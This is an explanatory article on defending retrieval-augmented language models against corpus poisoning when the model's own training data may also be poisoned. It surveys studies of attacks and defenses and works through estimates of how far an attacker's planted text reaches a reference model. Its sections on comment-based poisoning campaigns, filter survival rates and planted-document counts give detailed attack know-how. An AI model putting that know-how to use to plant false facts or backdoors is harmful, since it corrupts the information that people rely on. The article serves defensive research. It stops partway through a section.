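# Checking retrieved claims against independent sources when a model's own knowledge may be poisoned

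## How retrieval defenses use a model's own knowledge, and how poisoning breaks them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. A store holds the documents, which may be a company's files, an encyclopedia or the open web. A retriever picks the handful of documents closest to the question, and the model generates an answer from the question and those documents. Developers use RAG largely because a model's weights stay fixed after training, while they can add new documents to the store every day.

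Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, as when it answers a closed-book question, which comes with no retrieved text. The model learns it from training text, much of which developers scrape from the web. For many questions, a RAG system can therefore draw on both its document store and the model's weights, and one family of defenses compares the two. The comparison is useful as long as an attacker can corrupt only one of them.

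### Corpus poisoning

The document store is easier to attack than the model's own knowledge because anyone can publish a web page, and a retriever that indexes the page will return it whenever a question matches it closely enough. In corpus poisoning, an attacker places false documents in the store so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose.

Most later work starts from the form of the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025). A planted text succeeds if the retriever ranks it among the few documents it returns for the target question and the model then gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues treated the search for such texts as an optimization problem and solved it both for an attacker who can inspect the system's internals and for one who cannot. They measured the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's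 answer. This rate reached 90% with five planted texts per question in a store of millions. In the earlier preprint, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), it was 97% on Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, with 2,681,468 clean texts in the store and an attacker who could not see inside the system.

Five planted texts among 2.7 million can be enough because the model reads only perhaps five or ten documents, and the planted ones can fill most of those places. The later method in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a single planted text per question.

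### Comparing retrieved text with a closed-book answer

An obvious countermeasure is to check what the model would have answered without the documents. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a method that needs no extra training and works with any model that takes a prompt.

1. The system puts the question closed-book and asks the model for a short document that would answer it. The prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" where the information is uncertain. In the tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model produced 0.69 such documents per question on average, so it often offered nothing.
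2. The system adds this document to the retrieved ones and labels each by origin, own memory or external retrieval. The model then sorts the pile: it merges documents that give consistent information, keeps conflicting ones apart and throws out irrelevant ones.
3. For each group that remains, the model proposes an answer and a confidence score, "based on the credibility and agreement of the information". The highest-rated answer wins.

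Two of Wang and colleagues' worked examples show that the scoring rewards agreement between sources. Asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model first answered Zachary Levi from memory. Four retrieved documents gave Jason Lee, and the model scored Lee at 95% and its own earlier answer at 25%. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in the year of *Titanic*, the model answered Jack Nicholson from memory. Most of the retrieved pages were useless, but one also named Nicholson. The model scored that answer at 100% on the strength of this one match, and the stated reason was that memory and a reliable external source were consistent.

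There is decent evidence for consulting both a model's own knowledge and retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues collected 1,042 questions with ten Google results each and found that roughly 70% of the retrieved passages did not directly contain the right answer. On 19.2% of the questions, the model's closed-book answer (given without retrieval) conflicted with its retrieval-based answer, and one of the two was correct. The closed-book answer was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the retrieval-based answer in 52.6%, so always trusting the same source would be wrong about half the time. Astute RAG picked the correct answer about 80% of the time. However, these were ordinary search results, and their errors had not been planted.

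*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests its defense against deliberate attacks and filters the retrieved documents before comparing them with the model's own knowledge. Planted texts written for one question by one method tend to resemble each other more than legitimate documents do, so stage 1 splits the retrieved documents into two clusters by similarity and drops any cluster whose texts are suspiciously alike. A single planted text has no others to resemble, so in that case stage 1 is designed to keep nearly every document and leave the problem to stage 2, which is close to Astute RAG. There, the model writes a text of under 50 words from its own knowledge, consolidates it with the remaining documents, and gives a final answer after a warning that the external information may not be trustworthy. The two stages take three model calls instead of one and roughly double the running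 time.

The table gives the attack success rates that Zhou and colleagues measured on Natural Questions with the PoisonedRAG attack. The retriever returned five documents, so five planted texts could fill every place.

| Model | Planted texts per question | No defense | Stage 1 only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1 | 51% | 40% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
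| GPT-4o | 1 | 39% | 35% | 4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 5 | 88% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 80% | 6% | 1% |

With one planted text, most of the protection comes from stage 2. Parametric knowledge provides only part of that protection, because the stage 2 prompt also tells the model to ignore documents that dictate an answer. But when Zhou and colleagues removed the components one at a time, leaving out the closed-book text raised attack success. With five planted texts, the filter removes most of them, and the model uses parametric knowledge to answer when the filter leaves no retrieved texts. Llama's accuracy with five planted texts was 67% after stage 1 and 83% after both stages.

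Astute RAG, which has no filter, did worse in the same experiments. On MS MARCO, another set of search questions, Llama with Astute RAG gave the attacker's answer 41% of the time with one planted text and 73% with five. Its scoring takes into account how many documents support an answer, and an attacker can plant more documents. Both methods are still standard baselines. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares its defense, *TrustPropRAG*, with both.

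A much simpler defense, telling the model in its system prompt to be careful, also helps. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing attacks against DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Max on Natural Questions, varying three instructions in the prompt: keep the answer short, check the context for false information, and use real-world knowledge. Average attack success fell from 82.3% to 22.3% under prompts that led the model to correct false context. Averaging the fifteen combinations of attack and model in the paper's main table gives a slightly smaller drop, from about 77% to 27%. An appendix contains a fuller set of results.

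That is a large effect for two sentences of prompt, but some of it may come from letting the model write at length. The 77% condition included an instruction to be brief, which Dai and colleagues describe as suppressing correction, and the 27% condition left it out. The effect also depends on which sentence is used. By itself, the instruction to check the context brought the average to about 39%, and the instruction to use real-world knowledge brought it to about 43% (calculated). For GPT-4o mini under one of the attacks, the real-world-knowledge sentence left the rate unchanged at 73%.

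### What the comparison assumes

Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues give the same reason, in the same words, for counting a closed-book answer as evidence against a web page: parametric knowledge reflects the "consensus from extensive pre-training and instruction-tuning data". The idea is that a few planted pages can dominate five search results but not everything a developer scraped.

In these experiments the assumption held because the researchers wrote the planted texts themselves and put them only in the document store, long after the models had been trained. Zhou and colleagues' threat model likewise has the attacker adding documents to the external database. The questions were also favorable, because the models usually had a correct answer to set against the planted one. With no documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly and GPT-4o answered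 76%. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects that Wang and colleagues included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 29.8% correctly without documents. Newer models will do better than these 2024 ones, but there will always be subjects that the training text barely covers.

According to *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), these defenses fail when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or when the planted documents match what the model has already learned.

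In a hypothetical example, engineers completed a dam in 1962. From March 2025, an attacker publishes pages that give the completion year as 1971. This is claim A, which falsifies a fact that had been settled for decades before the campaign began. In 2026, the attacker starts publishing a second set of pages reporting that the dam failed a safety inspection that year. This is claim B, which invents a recent event.

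Suppose a user asks when the dam was completed, and the model's training text ends before March 2025. If the model has learned anything about the dam, its closed-book document gives 1962. The planted pages give 1971, so the system has to resolve the conflict, and it has a fair chance of choosing the right year. This is the situation in all the results above.

Now suppose the developer also trained the model on text from 2025 that included the attacker's pages, and those pages changed what the model states. The closed-book document gives 1971. This matches the planted pages in the store, so the consolidation step merges them into one group backed by both memory and external sources, the combination that earned 100% in the Oscar example. An accurate page conflicts with this group, so the instruction to discard conflicting documents now works against it. Even if a perfect stage 1 filter removed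 every planted page from the retrieved set, the closed-book document would bring the false year back in.

The weight of a matching closed-book answer depends on the probability that the model gives this answer if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it gives this answer if the claim is false. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a model gives the right year for such a dam 80% of the time, and that an unpoisoned model would give the particular wrong year 1971 only 2% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 0.80/0.02 = 40. If training on the attacker's pages has made the model about as likely to give 1971 as it would be to give a true year, the ratio becomes 0.80/0.80 = 1, and the match provides no evidence. A system that still multiplies the odds by 40 does worse than one that doesn't use the closed-book answer at all. In a real case, the ratio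 falls between these two values, depending on how likely planted text is to enter the training data and change the model's answer.

Claim B causes trouble sooner, even if nobody has poisoned the training data. A model whose training ended before 2026 cannot have learned about an inspection in 2026, so if it follows the prompt, it writes "I don't know". That leaves the system with only the retrieved pages, which the attacker wrote, and nothing to compare them with. If a later model trains on the planted reports, the comparison becomes misleading.

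### Evidence that training on false text changes the answer

All of this assumes that planted text can change what a model states closed-book. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test this by training models from scratch. The models had about 600 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, and the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. One of the four attacks was designed to instill false preferences, such as that California is larger than Texas, across 50 factual comparisons and 50 product comparisons. These preferences persisted after the usual further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They appeared without a secret trigger phrase, even on phrasings that the planted text had not used.

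The lower figure often quoted from the same work, 0.001%, is for a different attack, which makes the model produce gibberish when it encounters a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested false beliefs only at a rate of 0.1%, which works out to about 100 million tokens in a run of this size, a lot of text for a hundred comparisons. They caution that their runs covered only about 5% of the full training data for models of this design.

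*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) is closer to the dam example because its experiments began with models that already had the facts right. Developers often update an existing model by training it further on newly collected text, a process called continual pre-training. Churina and colleagues studied what happens to an established fact when the new text contradicts it.

They took well-known facts from general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation, and paired each with a plausible falsehood. For example, the hockey puck became a ball, and the atomic number of gold became 78 instead of 79. They wrote many texts for each version, in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic prose. The full collection covers 212 entities and 147,884 texts, but the training runs used only 52 of the entities to limit computation. They trained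 models from Qwen2.5, an open family from Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They set the poison ratio, the share of training texts that carried the false version, to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0.

To see which version a model favored, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two answers:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A positive value means that the model prefers the truth to the falsehood, and a negative value means the reverse. The models' written answers were also classified as correct, poisoned or ambiguous.

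The models preferred the falsehood in 5–9% of cases at a poisoning ratio of 0.1 and in 27–33% at 0.5. At 0.9 and 1.0, every model size did so in over 55% of cases, with a peak of about 64% in the largest. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100% poisoning, which does not fit the breakdown in its results; the breakdown seems the safer guide. Ambiguous answers stayed at around 25–35% throughout, so as the false share rose, the models moved from one definite answer to another rather than becoming less sure. This weakens a defense that relies on the model answering "I don't know", because a poisoned model has no particular tendency to give that answer.

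Models also changed abruptly, holding a preference through a long stretch of training and then flipping within a short one. At a ratio of 1.0, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. So a developer who spot-checks a fact partway through an update and finds it intact has learned little about the finished model.

Other ways of spotting the damage look no more promising. When Churina and colleagues asked early poisoned checkpoints (saved copies from the first 300 steps) to justify their false answers, the models gave fluent, relevant-sounding explanations, such as that helium has four protons. The explanations collapsed into repetition only after much more poisoning. Scores on TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, mostly stayed the same, although commonsense reasoning got markedly worse. The models also gave fewer correct answers when asked in Russian about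 facts poisoned in English, but the errors were more often ambiguous than outright false. Asking in another language might therefore give a faint warning that asking again in English would not, though this result covers only one language pair and a small set of facts.

The experiment shows that false text can replace a fact under concentrated exposure, but it does not measure how often this would happen with text from the web. The further training used only text about the tested facts. A real update contains billions of tokens about everything else, so statements about any one dam would be a tiny fraction of it, and the experiment did not test whether so small a fraction can replace a fact. Churina and colleagues also note that models above 7 billion parameters remain untested.

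The two figures in this research also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues' 0.1% is a share of all training data, whereas Churina and colleagues' ratio of 0.1 means that one in ten statements about the facts in question is false. An attacker can often change the second figure more easily. If forty web pages correctly state when the dam was completed, another forty with a false date raise the ratio to 0.5, regardless of the size of the web.

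On that reading, claim A is harder to plant because the right year has been in print for decades, and every honest mention lowers the ratio. Churina and colleagues also found that specialized and time-specific items shifted less than common, concrete facts, which would help protect a completion year, although a sample of 52 entities is too small to rely on heavily. Claim B has no honest text to compete with, since nobody writes pages to report that a dam did *not* fail an inspection. Whatever the training text contains about the event comes from the attacker, so the ratio is 1.0 from the first planted page. Churina and colleagues tested only falsehoods that replaced a true fact, not invented events, but it would be surprising if a falsehood with no competitor were harder to teach.

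Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues ran their defenses on a model that had trained on the planted claim, so there is no measured attack success rate for cases where both the model and the retrieved text are poisoned. Poisoning the model as well would almost certainly weaken the defenses. For claim A, the defense needs a source that the March 2025 campaign did not affect, and for claim B, it needs one that covers 2026 and that the attacker did not write.

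## Estimating whether the attacker reached a source

Replacing the model's own knowledge with another source helps only if the attacker has not corrupted that source too. A reference is any model, corpus or other source that a system uses to check a retrieved claim. It is independent if, when it agrees with a false claim, the attacker who planted the claim had no part in causing that agreement. The definition covers only false claims because agreement with a true claim does no harm, whatever its cause.

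Suppose a second model gives 1971 as the year the dam was completed, matching the attacker's pages. The definition compares this answer with the one the model would have given if the attacker had never run the campaign. If it would still have given 1971, perhaps because an old directory misprinted the year, the match is an ordinary error. If it would have given 1962, the attacker has produced both the claim and its apparent confirmation.

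Independence depends on the claim as well as the reference. A model whose training text ends in December 2025 may have picked up the false completion year, which the attacker began publishing in March 2025, but it cannot have picked up the inspection story from 2026. Independence is also a matter of degree, since a defender can rarely find out exactly what went into a model. The reach probability, r, is the chance that the attacker's campaign got into a given reference and changed what it states about the claim, so r = 0 for a fully independent reference.

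Philosophers have debated a similar question about human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice should side with the more numerous camp, and gave the example of a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever he believes. Counting the followers seems pointless, because they would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's argument relies on a "non-independence principle" that is not true in general. A reference that is certain to repeat the attacker's claim is like one of the guru's followers, but a reference that the attacker only *may* have reached still provides some evidence.

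### Shared exposure, shared errors and shared documents

The reach probability measures shared exposure, meaning the attacker's campaign got into both the document store and the reference. This can happen even when the two have no business connection, because separate developers crawl the same web.

People often confuse shared exposure with error correlation, the degree to which two references give the same wrong answers to the same questions. Errors can be correlated without an attacker. For example, two models that learned from the same misprinted directory will give the same wrong year. Researchers can measure error correlation by comparing models' mistakes on questions with known answers, as a later section describes. But this provides little evidence about shared exposure to a recent campaign, because the attacker planted nothing about the test questions. Two models could make quite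 different mistakes on a benchmark and still both give 1971 for the dam.

A defender can also destroy independence during the check itself by showing the reference the retrieved text. A second model asked to judge a claim from the retrieved pages is reading the attacker's text, so its agreement partly reflects how convincing that text is. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, undefended models gave the attacker's answer 39–73% of the time with one planted text among five documents. A reference used this way could have a similar reach probability, even if its training data is clean. The defender should therefore ask the reference a closed-book question that doesn't contain the claimed answer.

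### How much one agreement is worth

In the earlier dam calculation, a match multiplied the odds by 40 for an unpoisoned model and by 1 for a thoroughly poisoned one. The reach probability determines where the multiplier falls between these extremes.

Let *a* be the probability that the reference gives the claimed answer when the claim is true. Let *e* be the probability that it gives this answer when the claim is false and the attacker has not reached it. If the claim is false, agreement can come about in two ways. With probability r, the campaign reached the reference, which now repeats the claim. With probability 1 − r, the campaign missed it, and the reference makes the same error unaided with probability *e*. The Bayes factor, the number by which an agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true, is therefore

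Bayes factor = P(agreement | claim true) / P(agreement | claim false) = a / (r + (1 − r)e)

This assumes that every false claim was planted. If some are honest mistakes, it overestimates r, which is the safer error.

By the same reasoning, the reference disagrees with probability 1 − a when the claim is true and (1 − r)(1 − e) when it is false. The table uses a = 0.9 and e = 0.05, made-up values for a fairly well-informed reference.

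| Reach probability r | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Disagreement divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | about 1 | about 1 |

A reach probability of only 0.05 halves the value of an agreement. Errors without an attacker are rare, so poisoning soon becomes the most likely explanation for a false match, even when its probability is small. A more accurate reference hardly helps, because even if *e* were zero, the factor would be a/r, which is 3 at r = 0.3. Similarly, a one-in-a-billion chance of a coincidental DNA match means little if the laboratory mixes up samples once in a thousand tests.

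Disagreement keeps much more of its value as evidence. At r = 0.3 it still divides the odds that the claim is true by about 6.7, because a reference that the attacker had reached would have agreed. A defender who starts at even odds ends at about 73% after an agreement and 13% after a disagreement. A reference that the attacker may have reached is therefore worth consulting, as long as the system treats its disagreement as a warning and gives little weight to its agreement.

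This asymmetry applies only to claims the attacker is promoting. Suppose the retrieved page correctly gives 1962 and the campaign for 1971 has a 0.3 chance of having reached the reference. The reference then disagrees with the true claim with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 instead of 0.1, so its disagreement divides the odds by only about 2.6. A system that can't tell which side the attacker is on should use the smaller divisor.

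The defender will rarely know r precisely. The correct value to use in the formula is r's average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and using the most likely value instead can give a very different answer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer removes all comment sections before training, which would make r zero, and a 10% chance that it keeps them, which would make r 0.9. The average is 0.09, so an agreement multiplies the odds by 6.6. Using the most likely value, zero, would multiply them by 18.

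### When the reference has no answer

The calculation so far assumes that the reference always covers the claim. Many references often don't, and a system that counts missing information as disagreement will reject true claims about obscure subjects.

Take a reference that covers only half of such questions and is otherwise as accurate as the one in the table. If the claim is true, it agrees with probability 0.45, disagrees with probability 0.05 and stays silent with probability 0.5. If the claim is false and the attacker has missed the reference, the figures are 0.025, 0.475 and 0.5. At r = 0.3, the results are:

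- Disagreement still divides the odds by about 6.7.
- Agreement multiplies them by only 1.4, compared with 2.7 for a reference that always answers.
- Silence also multiplies them by 1.4.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the reference may be poisoned, because poisoning gives it an answer where it would otherwise probably have had none. Silence becomes slightly stronger evidence, since a poisoned reference would have given an answer. That gain depends entirely on the estimate of r, so it seems wiser to set the factor for silence to 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

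A claim's absence from a reference is strong evidence against it only when the reference would almost certainly have included it if it were true. Suppose a regulator's register lists 90% of failed dam inspections and an attacker has almost no way of altering it. If a dam is missing from the register, the odds that it failed drop by a factor of nearly ten. A model whose training ended before the inspection would have no record of the result whether the dam passed or failed, so the absence of a record there leaves the odds unchanged.

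### Dating the claim and listing the channels

To estimate r, a defender first needs the date the claim appeared. If a reference's text ends before that date, r is close to zero and the other steps are unnecessary. The attacker controls the date printed on a page, so the date an outside crawler stored the page is better evidence. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training datasets draw on, publishes both the stored pages and an index. A defender can also compare stored copies of a page to see when a sentence was added.

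Next, the defender lists the places where the attacker could write and the reference's developer would read. These include the attacker's own website, comment sections on other people's sites, and Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe how an attacker could time edits so that they end up in the copies of Wikipedia that developers download, even if volunteers later revert the edits.

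A defender can leave advertisements off the list of channels an attacker might have used to reach a source. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the page's HTML contains only an empty placeholder until a browser runs the advertising code. When they loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser, most slots filled, but three-quarters of the advertisements were in frames that the surrounding page cannot read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

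### Multiplying the stages: HALFLIFE

For each remaining channel, the defender estimates the chance that the attacker's text passes each stage on its way into the training set, then multiplies these chances. Graf and colleagues call their version of this method HALFLIFE and apply it to public comments. They took real pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release, replaced existing comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

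| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives the conversion from HTML to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | about 0.13% |

The pass rates of the three filter stages multiply to about 5.5%, so the overall estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The rates can be multiplied because each stage counts only the pages that passed the one before. The filters evaluate whole pages and don't check specifically for planted text. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, not much higher than 5.5%.

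The 0.13% figure is the chance that one attempt on one randomly chosen page puts one copy into the corpus. It is not r, because a campaign consists of many attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which at p = 0.0013 is about 73% for a thousand pages.

An attacker who looks for comment sections will skip the 96.6% of pages without them, so the relevant figure for a targeted campaign is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4% per posted comment. However, in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, about 23%, accepted a comment without an account. If the attacker creates no accounts and picks pages at random, the overall figure falls to about 0.03%.

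Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, so planted text must also survive the rewriting. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase 300 poisoned pages, claims that one product or company was better than another survived in 65.3% of them, while strings of random characters survived in about 1%. Rewriting therefore offers fairly weak protection against fluent false statements, the kind of planted text that matters here.

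These are all laboratory estimates. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites. Their pages came from an existing crawl, so the calculation leaves out the chance that a crawler never visits a page.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial field check. The researchers studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including a service that generates subtly wrong text and code and "tarpits" that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Of eight public addresses where Reddit users said such tools were running, three had output in Common Crawl's releases for the first half of 2026, totalling 564 distinct documents. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one produced its text only in a browser, one returned rate-limit messages, one served ordinary blog pages, and one did not appear in the archive. The researchers also found one tarpit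 page in FineWeb, a released training dataset.

They then put the wrong text from the poisoning service through three public filtering pipelines. DCLM-baseline kept 0.1% of it, FineWeb kept 13.0% and C4 kept 50.8%. Most removals came from a rule about words without letters, which also removed genuine technical documentation, and no pipeline removed text for being false. A defender who does not know which pipeline a developer uses could be wrong by a factor of 500 at this stage alone. The choice of pipeline also affects all the attacker's pages at once, so the formula for N attempts, which assumes they are independent, overestimates the attacker's chance of success. It is better to calculate r separately for a strict and a lenient pipeline and take a weighted average.

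The two papers differ on how much an attacker gains by tailoring text to the filters. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues raised the survival of tarpit text from 16.4% to 91.9% by adding a period to the end of each paragraph. The results probably differ because a commenter controls only a small part of the page, while a tarpit operator controls everything the filter scores.

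### From inclusion to a changed answer

To reach a source, the planted text must also change what the reference states. Graf and colleagues connect their estimate to the best-known threshold in this area, from Souly and colleagues, who trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 every model learned to produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. An attacker using automated commenting could get 250 pages into the corpus, either by attempting about 190,000 random pages at an inclusion rate of 0.13% or by posting about 6,300 comments on pages that accept them.

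But the 250-document result is about backdoors, and there are good reasons not to apply it to false facts. A trigger phrase hardly appears elsewhere, so no legitimate text trains the model to respond to it differently, whereas a false completion year has to compete with every page that gives the right one. The poisoned documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment of 37.5 words is perhaps 50 tokens inside somebody else's page. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive chatbot training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

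Graf and colleagues' own training runs are more relevant here, though they concern brand preferences rather than facts. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with planted comments favoring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. The planted share of training tokens was 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. Before and after instruction tuning on clean conversations, they measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the difference in this rate, in percentage points, from an unpoisoned model of the same size.

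| Model size | Raw model, 0.001% planted | Raw model, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The models shifted clearly before instruction tuning. After tuning, about 40% of the effect at the highest dose remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% remained in the two largest. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shift was about the same at all three doses, which suggests that much of it may be noise. When the planted text lacked question-and-answer labels, as an ordinary comment would, the effect on this model after tuning was −0.3 points.

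These doses are also large in absolute terms. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments on a single pair of companies. A campaign that got 250 comments into the corpus would deliver far less than the lowest dose tested.

Instruction tuning does not solve the problem, since Zhang and colleagues' false comparisons, described earlier, survived it. Their planted text imitated chat conversations, which may have helped it carry over to a chatbot. Graf and colleagues' largest model has 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so their results don't support confident conclusions about commercial systems.

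Other experiments measure how many documents it takes to make a model accept a false fact. In one test in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers further trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The model's acceptance rate rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. At those rates, an attacker who put hundreds of documents about a false fact into the training data would still fail more often than not.

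*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) obtained much higher rates with 1,000 short statements per fact, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. On direct questions, eight models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then asked the same models yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and applied a fixed rule to the answers to pick a capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false one in 2.7–21.3% of games. Part of the gap comes from the rule, which can correct one wrong answer in seven, but the smallest model also favored the false side only 42.4% of the time on single questions.

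How a defender phrases the question therefore affects r. Neither phrasing is always safer. In a lighter run of 500 statements, some models still preferred the true capital when asked directly, although their yes-or-no answers had moved toward the false one. In another experiment, models trained on false social media posts about Australian bushfires repeated the story of mass arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, sometimes without the inflated number from the posts. Asking only for the number could have made such a model appear unpoisoned.

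The content of the falsehood also matters. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that opened with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, and a wrong completion year is highly plausible. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a related effect for problems that appeared in training once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The probability share of right answers fell from 5 points above an even split to 7 points below it when the wrong answers followed a pattern the model could learn. If this carries over to facts, an attacker's consistent false story has an advantage over honest writers' scattered errors.

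### Estimating r for the dam

Suppose the attacker posts 5,000 comments giving 1971 as the completion year, and the reference is a model trained on web text from 2025. With a 4% chance of inclusion per comment, about 200 reach the corpus. The next step is to estimate how many honest pages in the corpus give the right year.

If there are 1,800 honest pages, one statement in ten is false. At that ratio, Churina and colleagues found that models preferred the falsehood in 5–9% of cases, so r is perhaps 0.07 and an agreement multiplies the odds by 7.7. If the dam is obscure and there are only 200 honest pages, half the statements are false. At that ratio, models preferred the falsehood in 27–33% of cases, and an agreement multiplies the odds by about 2.7. These values of r may well be too high, since Churina and colleagues used such concentrated exposure and Graf and colleagues' results suggest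 that later tuning removes some of the effect. A more lenient filter would raise them.

In the invented inspection failure example, the model might be trained on web text from 2026. No honest page competes with the attacker's, and the rate at full poisoning was over 55%, so r might be 0.6. If the model would nearly always know about a real failure, its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.5. If it would know only half the time, which is optimistic for a local inspection, the factor is 0.45/0.61, or about 0.74. Agreement then counts slightly *against* the claim, because the model is more likely to have learned of the failure from the attacker than from a genuine report.

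## Asking a model trained before the claim appeared

An attacker cannot reach a reference that was finished before the campaign began. The attacker began publishing the dam's false completion year in March 2025, so a model trained only on earlier text has a reach probability of zero if the dates are correct.

Two kinds of model can serve as such a reference. A dated checkpoint is a saved version of a model whose training text ends at a known date, so an ordinary model released before the claim appeared will work. A point-in-time model is trained only on text that existed before a date its developers chose. Most of the point-in-time models described below come from finance researchers, who want to test forecasts of past events with a model that was not trained on the outcomes.

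The model's cutoff, the date its training text ends, must come after the fact became public, or the model cannot have learned it. It must also come before the attacker started, or the model may have learned the falsehood instead. For the completion year, the cutoff can fall anywhere from 1962 to March 2025. For a claim about turbines that engineers replaced in 2022, it would have to fall between 2022 and the start of the campaign.

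### The procedure

1. Date the claim by the earliest copy that an outside crawler stored. The campaign may have begun before any crawler noticed it, so the true start could be earlier.
2. Choose the most recent checkpoint that ends before this date, with a margin.
3. Ask the question closed-book in several wordings, none of which contains the claimed answer.
4. Record support if the answers match the claim, contradiction if they consistently give something else, and silence if the model gives no answer or its answers disagree with each other.

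For point-in-time models, a margin of a year between the model's label and the claim's first appearance seems sensible, because a label such as "2024" can be ambiguous. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorted web pages by the year in which a crawler fetched them and built training sets for 2013 to 2024, but in one place it describes the 2024 model as containing only data from before 2024. For an ordinary model, the release date is a firmer limit than the developer's stated cutoff, since released weights cannot contain anything written after the release.

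Several wordings are needed because phrasing can change the answer, as Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals showed. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used a rule of this kind when language models interpreted central-bank documents. They put each question in three wordings and scored each by comparing the probabilities of two possible answers. To remove any built-in preference for one answer, they subtracted the score the model gave when "N/A" replaced the document. The system abstained unless all three corrected scores favored the same answer. The rule slightly worsened their economic forecasts, so the case for using it here rests more on caution than on measured gains.

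A defender can also give the model a question that mentions neither 1962 nor 1971 and compare the probabilities it assigns to each year as a continuation. This works with a raw model, which has had no chatbot training and tends to continue text instead of answering questions.

### Claims A and B

For claim A, the false completion year, the old model's usefulness depends on how much it knows about dams. The table uses two made-up models with a reach probability of zero. Both give the wrong year 1971 only 2% of the time when the claim is false.

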